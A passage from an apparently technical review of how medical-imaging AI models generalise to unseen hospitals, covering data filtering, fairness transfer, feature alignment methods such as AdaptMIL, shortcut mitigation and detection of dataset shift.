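| 50% | 0.439 | 0.417 | 0.457 |
| Natural share | 0.680 | 0.679 | 0.604 |

Random sampling scored higher in 12 of the 14 comparisons, though many of the gaps are small relative to the variation between networks. These scores combine familiar and unfamiliar centres, but the researchers also measured how well the networks outlined tumours at each kind of centre. Averaged over the seven training sets, Dice was lower at the unfamiliar centres by 0.054 with random sampling, 0.058 with tissue-feature clusters and 0.077 with ImageNet-feature clusters. Clustering therefore did not make the networks less sensitive to a change of centre.

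Varnava and colleagues then used an equivalence test to find models that performed about equally well at familiar and unfamiliar centres. Only two of the 21 models passed for both tumour and healthy patches, and one of them used random sampling. Combining these two models gave the paper's headline F1 score of 0.805. But the researchers chose them using the same slides on which they calculated the score, so data from the unfamiliar centres influenced the selection.

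The equivalence test was also lenient, because its margin was the average gap between familiar and unfamiliar centres across the 21 models, plus an allowance for uncertainty. If every model had done much worse at the unfamiliar centres, the margin would have been wider.

### Removing demographic shortcuts

A filter aimed at a shortcut is usually meant to close a performance gap between groups. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a gap that closes at the training hospital stays closed elsewhere. They used training methods with a similar aim rather than deleting images. They examined age, race, sex, and the combination of sex and race as possible shortcuts.

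The researchers trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four labels and six training methods. One method resampled the data to balance the groups, another gave more weight to the group with the worst results, and adversarial methods were designed to remove demographic information from the features. The fairness gap was the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients whom the model missed or called healthy.

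For an enlarged heart, ordinary training produced a gap of about 20 points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Reweighting the worst group or removing age from the features closed this gap on new MIMIC-CXR patients while keeping a similar AUROC. Rebalancing also reduced gaps in some cases. However, for the "no finding" label, fairer models had lower F1 scores and larger differences in calibration between groups.

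Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on CheXpert, PadChest, ChestX-ray14 and two other collections, which had supplied no training data. Models with a high AUROC on MIMIC-CXR reliably had a high AUROC on the outside data, but fairness did not transfer as reliably. The correlation between a model's fairness gap on MIMIC-CXR and its gap on the outside data was negative for five of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, and weakly positive for three. It was −0.50 for collapsed lung with groups defined by sex and race, so models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair on the outside data.

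The reason is that a new hospital can affect the groups differently:

new gap = old gap + (change for group 1 − change for group 2)

A network trained on CheXpert misclassified sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate on CheXpert images. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of about three points. Removing the gap at the training hospital therefore does not ensure that error rates for women and men will change by the same amount at another hospital.

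The researchers also compared eight ways of choosing a model based on its MIMIC-CXR results with an "oracle" that chose the fairest model using the outside data. On average, choosing the model whose features contained the least information about the patient's group came closer to the oracle than choosing the one with the smallest gap on MIMIC-CXR. The paper's p-values for this comparison are as small as 10⁻⁹³, but they appear to come from resampling the same 42 test settings 1,000 times, so they overstate the certainty.

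This is a warning for developers who tune a filter to maximise worst-group accuracy at the training hospital, as D3M allows. It is not direct evidence that the filter would fail, because a fairness gap and worst-group accuracy measure different things. For example, a model that misses half the patients in both groups has no fairness gap, even though it performs poorly for both.

### Using the target hospital's images

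When the new hospital is known, developers can use its data instead of guessing what the hospital will be like. *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology* (2022) describes a Dutch model for detecting breast-cancer metastases that was trained on data from several centres with extensive augmentation, but still needed retraining in a new clinical setting.

Retraining normally requires labels, but a hospital may have many slides that no pathologist has labelled. Discrepancy minimisation uses these slides to make a model's features more similar across hospitals. Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, applied it to two pathology foundation models. They fine-tuned each model to reduce

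loss = classification error on labelled source images + 1.5 × discrepancy

The discrepancy comes from a measure called the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average k(s, s′) + average k(t, t′) − 2 × average k(s, t)

Here s and s′ are features of images from the source hospital, t and t′ are features of images from the target, and k measures the similarity of two images' features. If the average similarity is 0.8 within each hospital and 0.5 between them, the result is 0.6. Raising the average similarity between hospitals to 0.75 reduces the result to 0.1.

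Vardi and colleagues calculate the discrepancy separately for each diagnosis, so that the model aligns each cancer type with the same type at the other hospital. Because the target images have no labels, the method uses the model's own predictions in their place, and wrong predictions can lead it to align different cancers.

The team tested the method on two types of lung cancer, using 300 patches from each of six hospitals. The table shows the percent balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each type) before and after alignment.

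| Test images | UNI | CONCH v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Target patches used for alignment | 78.8 → 84.9 | 76.2 → 84.3 |
| Other patches from the target hospital | 79.0 → 84.3 | 77.2 → 82.8 |
| Target where one cancer type makes up 70% | 78.8 → 80.5 | 76.5 → 79.0 |
| Unseen hospitals | 81.6 → 83.8 | 80.5 → 82.5 |

Most of the gain remained when the model was tested on other patches from the target hospital. The gain was much smaller when the cancer types were unbalanced, and real hospitals rarely have equal numbers of each. For the unseen hospitals, the researchers aligned labelled data from four training hospitals and used no data from the target. The gain was only about two points, but training on four hospitals had already raised the starting accuracy and left less room to improve.

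The same method can fail when a model has to diagnose a whole slide. A slide has thousands of patches but often only one label, so the model learns an attention weight for each patch that sets how much the patch contributes to the diagnosis. In *AdaptMIL* (2026), Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues found that training the attention weights and the alignment together often lowered accuracy. In one example, the 50 patches with the most attention received 2.8 times their usual share. The model had reduced the measured discrepancy by changing which patches it used, not by making the hospitals' features more alike.

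AdaptMIL separates the two tasks. It first gives every patch equal weight while it learns to align the features. It then freezes that alignment and learns the attention weights from labelled source slides alone. The researchers tested it on new slides from each target hospital. These are the balanced accuracies for detecting cancer, averaged over all pairs of Camelyon17 hospitals:

| Foundation model | No adaptation | Alignment and attention together | AdaptMIL |
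|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 72.8% | 72.3% | 78.9% |
| CONCH-1.5 | 96.4% | 86.1% | 95.6% |
| H0-mini | 81.2% | 70.3% | 89.3% |

Across these and two other tasks, AdaptMIL did better than no adaptation in eight of nine settings, while training everything together did worse than it in seven. Some of the benefit came from training in two stages. On lung cancer, two-stage training without alignment raised UNI's accuracy from 79.8% to 81.4%, and adding alignment raised it to 85.8%.

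The choice of foundation model mattered even more for detecting cancer. CONCH-1.5 without adaptation was far more accurate than UNI with adaptation. Neither paper compared alignment with filtering, so it is unknown which would help more or whether they would work well together.

### Changing how the model trains

Developers can also keep every image and train the model to ignore a known shortcut. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several ways to do this. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert images, and the patient's sex predicted the label in 95% of the training images. Another was to detect drusen (deposits under the retina), and the shortcut was an artificial change to the image's frequencies.

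Their rebalancing method showed the model rare combinations of label and shortcut more often, without deleting any images. The researchers used subsampling only to create the test sets and the training data in which label and shortcut were linked. When 95% of images fit the shortcut, balancing the data requires showing each counterexample 19 times as often relative to the other images. Undersampling to the same balance would keep only 10% of the training set.

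Other methods split a network's features into one part for the disease and another for the shortcut. They penalised any statistical dependence between the two parts, which can be measured with distance correlation or mutual information. The table gives AUROC.

| Method | Chest X-rays, no link at test | Chest X-rays, link reversed | Retinal scans, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
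| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

On chest X-rays, rebalancing alone did almost as well as the best methods and took about two minutes to train, compared with 52 for the mutual-information method. On retinal scans, combining rebalancing with distance correlation was noticeably better. The benefits were generally smaller when the link in the training data was weaker.

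These results support correcting the training data when the shortcut is known. They don't show that deletion would work as well as repetition, and the test images came from the same collections as the training images. For evidence from outside data, Müller and Berens cite work on COVID-19 X-rays by DeGrave and colleagues (2021). Almost all the positive images in one widely used dataset came from a single source. Careful curation to avoid such links between source and diagnosis improved performance on outside data, even though it left a smaller dataset. But models could still switch to another shortcut after developers removed the first.

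Training methods can also target differences between scanners and stains. Filiot and colleagues used such training to make ten pathology models more robust, and developers can apply it before they know where a model will be used.

### Identifying the shift first

The best remedy depends on what has changed. If only the disease rate differs, a developer can recalibrate the model without retraining it:

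new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at the new hospital / odds of disease in training)

Suppose a model calibrated to Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2% gives a patient a 50% chance of pneumonia. At the NIH's rate of 1.2%, the corrected chance is 2.3%. The correction does not change how the model ranks patients. If the scanner has changed rather than the pneumonia rate, aligning the features or adjusting the images would be more suitable.

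Roschewitz and colleagues developed a way to distinguish these cases using unlabelled images from the new hospital:

1. Compare the model's predictions on the new images with its predictions on a reference set. Separately, compare the images' features, using a self-supervised network and MMD.
2. If either comparison finds a difference, estimate the new disease rate from the predictions.
3. Resample the reference set to match that rate, then compare the features again. If they no longer differ, the disease rate explains the shift.
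4. If the features still differ, the images themselves have changed. The disease rate has probably changed as well if the predictions differed before the resampling but not after it.

The procedure must compare both predictions and features. On mammograms from 250 examinations, comparing predictions detected only 25% of scanner changes, while comparing features from trained networks detected at least 80%. With 1,000 test images, the full procedure correctly identified 95% of changes in disease rate and 85% of mixed shifts.

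The researchers created these shifts by resampling existing datasets, so the accuracy may be lower at a real new hospital. The procedure cannot distinguish a new scanner from a different patient population, and it does not check whether doctors apply the labels differently. A shortcut could also distort the result, because step 2 estimates the disease rate from the model's own predictions. If the model treats hospital B's scanner as a sign of health, a new hospital with the same scanner may appear to have few sick patients. Developers should therefore check a small labelled sample before choosing a remedy.

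### When nothing is known about the hospital

A filter designed without information about the new hospital can only correct faults that are visible in the training data. It can remove wrong labels or weaken a link between hospital and disease that is unlikely to hold elsewhere. Filtering cannot add examples of a stain or scanner that no training hospital used, and deleting unusual images could make the model less robust to new stains or scanners.

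Removing a shortcut can lower accuracy at an unseen hospital. If chest tubes are common there, for example, a model trained on filtered data might have a lower average score than one that relies on the tubes, but find more of the patients who have not yet been treated. Developers should therefore measure accuracy on those patients separately.

The best evidence that filtering helps at an unseen hospital is still Patsatzi and colleagues' experiment with CT scans. Models pretrained on selected data clearly outperformed those pretrained on a random subset, but barely outperformed those pretrained on all the data. For chest X-rays, no published study appears to have compared image-level filtering with random removal at a hospital whose data were not used for training or selection.

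A developer with data from five hospitals could run such a test by setting one aside. They would hold out each of the other four in turn, filter and train on the remaining three, and choose the cut-off that works best across the held-out hospitals. With five cut-offs and ten runs of each per held-out hospital, this takes 200 training runs, plus another 200 to tune random removal the same way. They would then train models on the full, filtered and randomly reduced data from all four hospitals and compare them once at the fifth.

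Small gains would still be hard to detect. If results varied between runs as much as in Camelyon17-WILDS, detecting a two-point difference between the filtered and random-removal models would take about 80 runs of each. Pretrained networks may vary less and need fewer runs. The test would also cover only one hospital, so the developer would need to repeat it at several others to learn whether the gain is typical.
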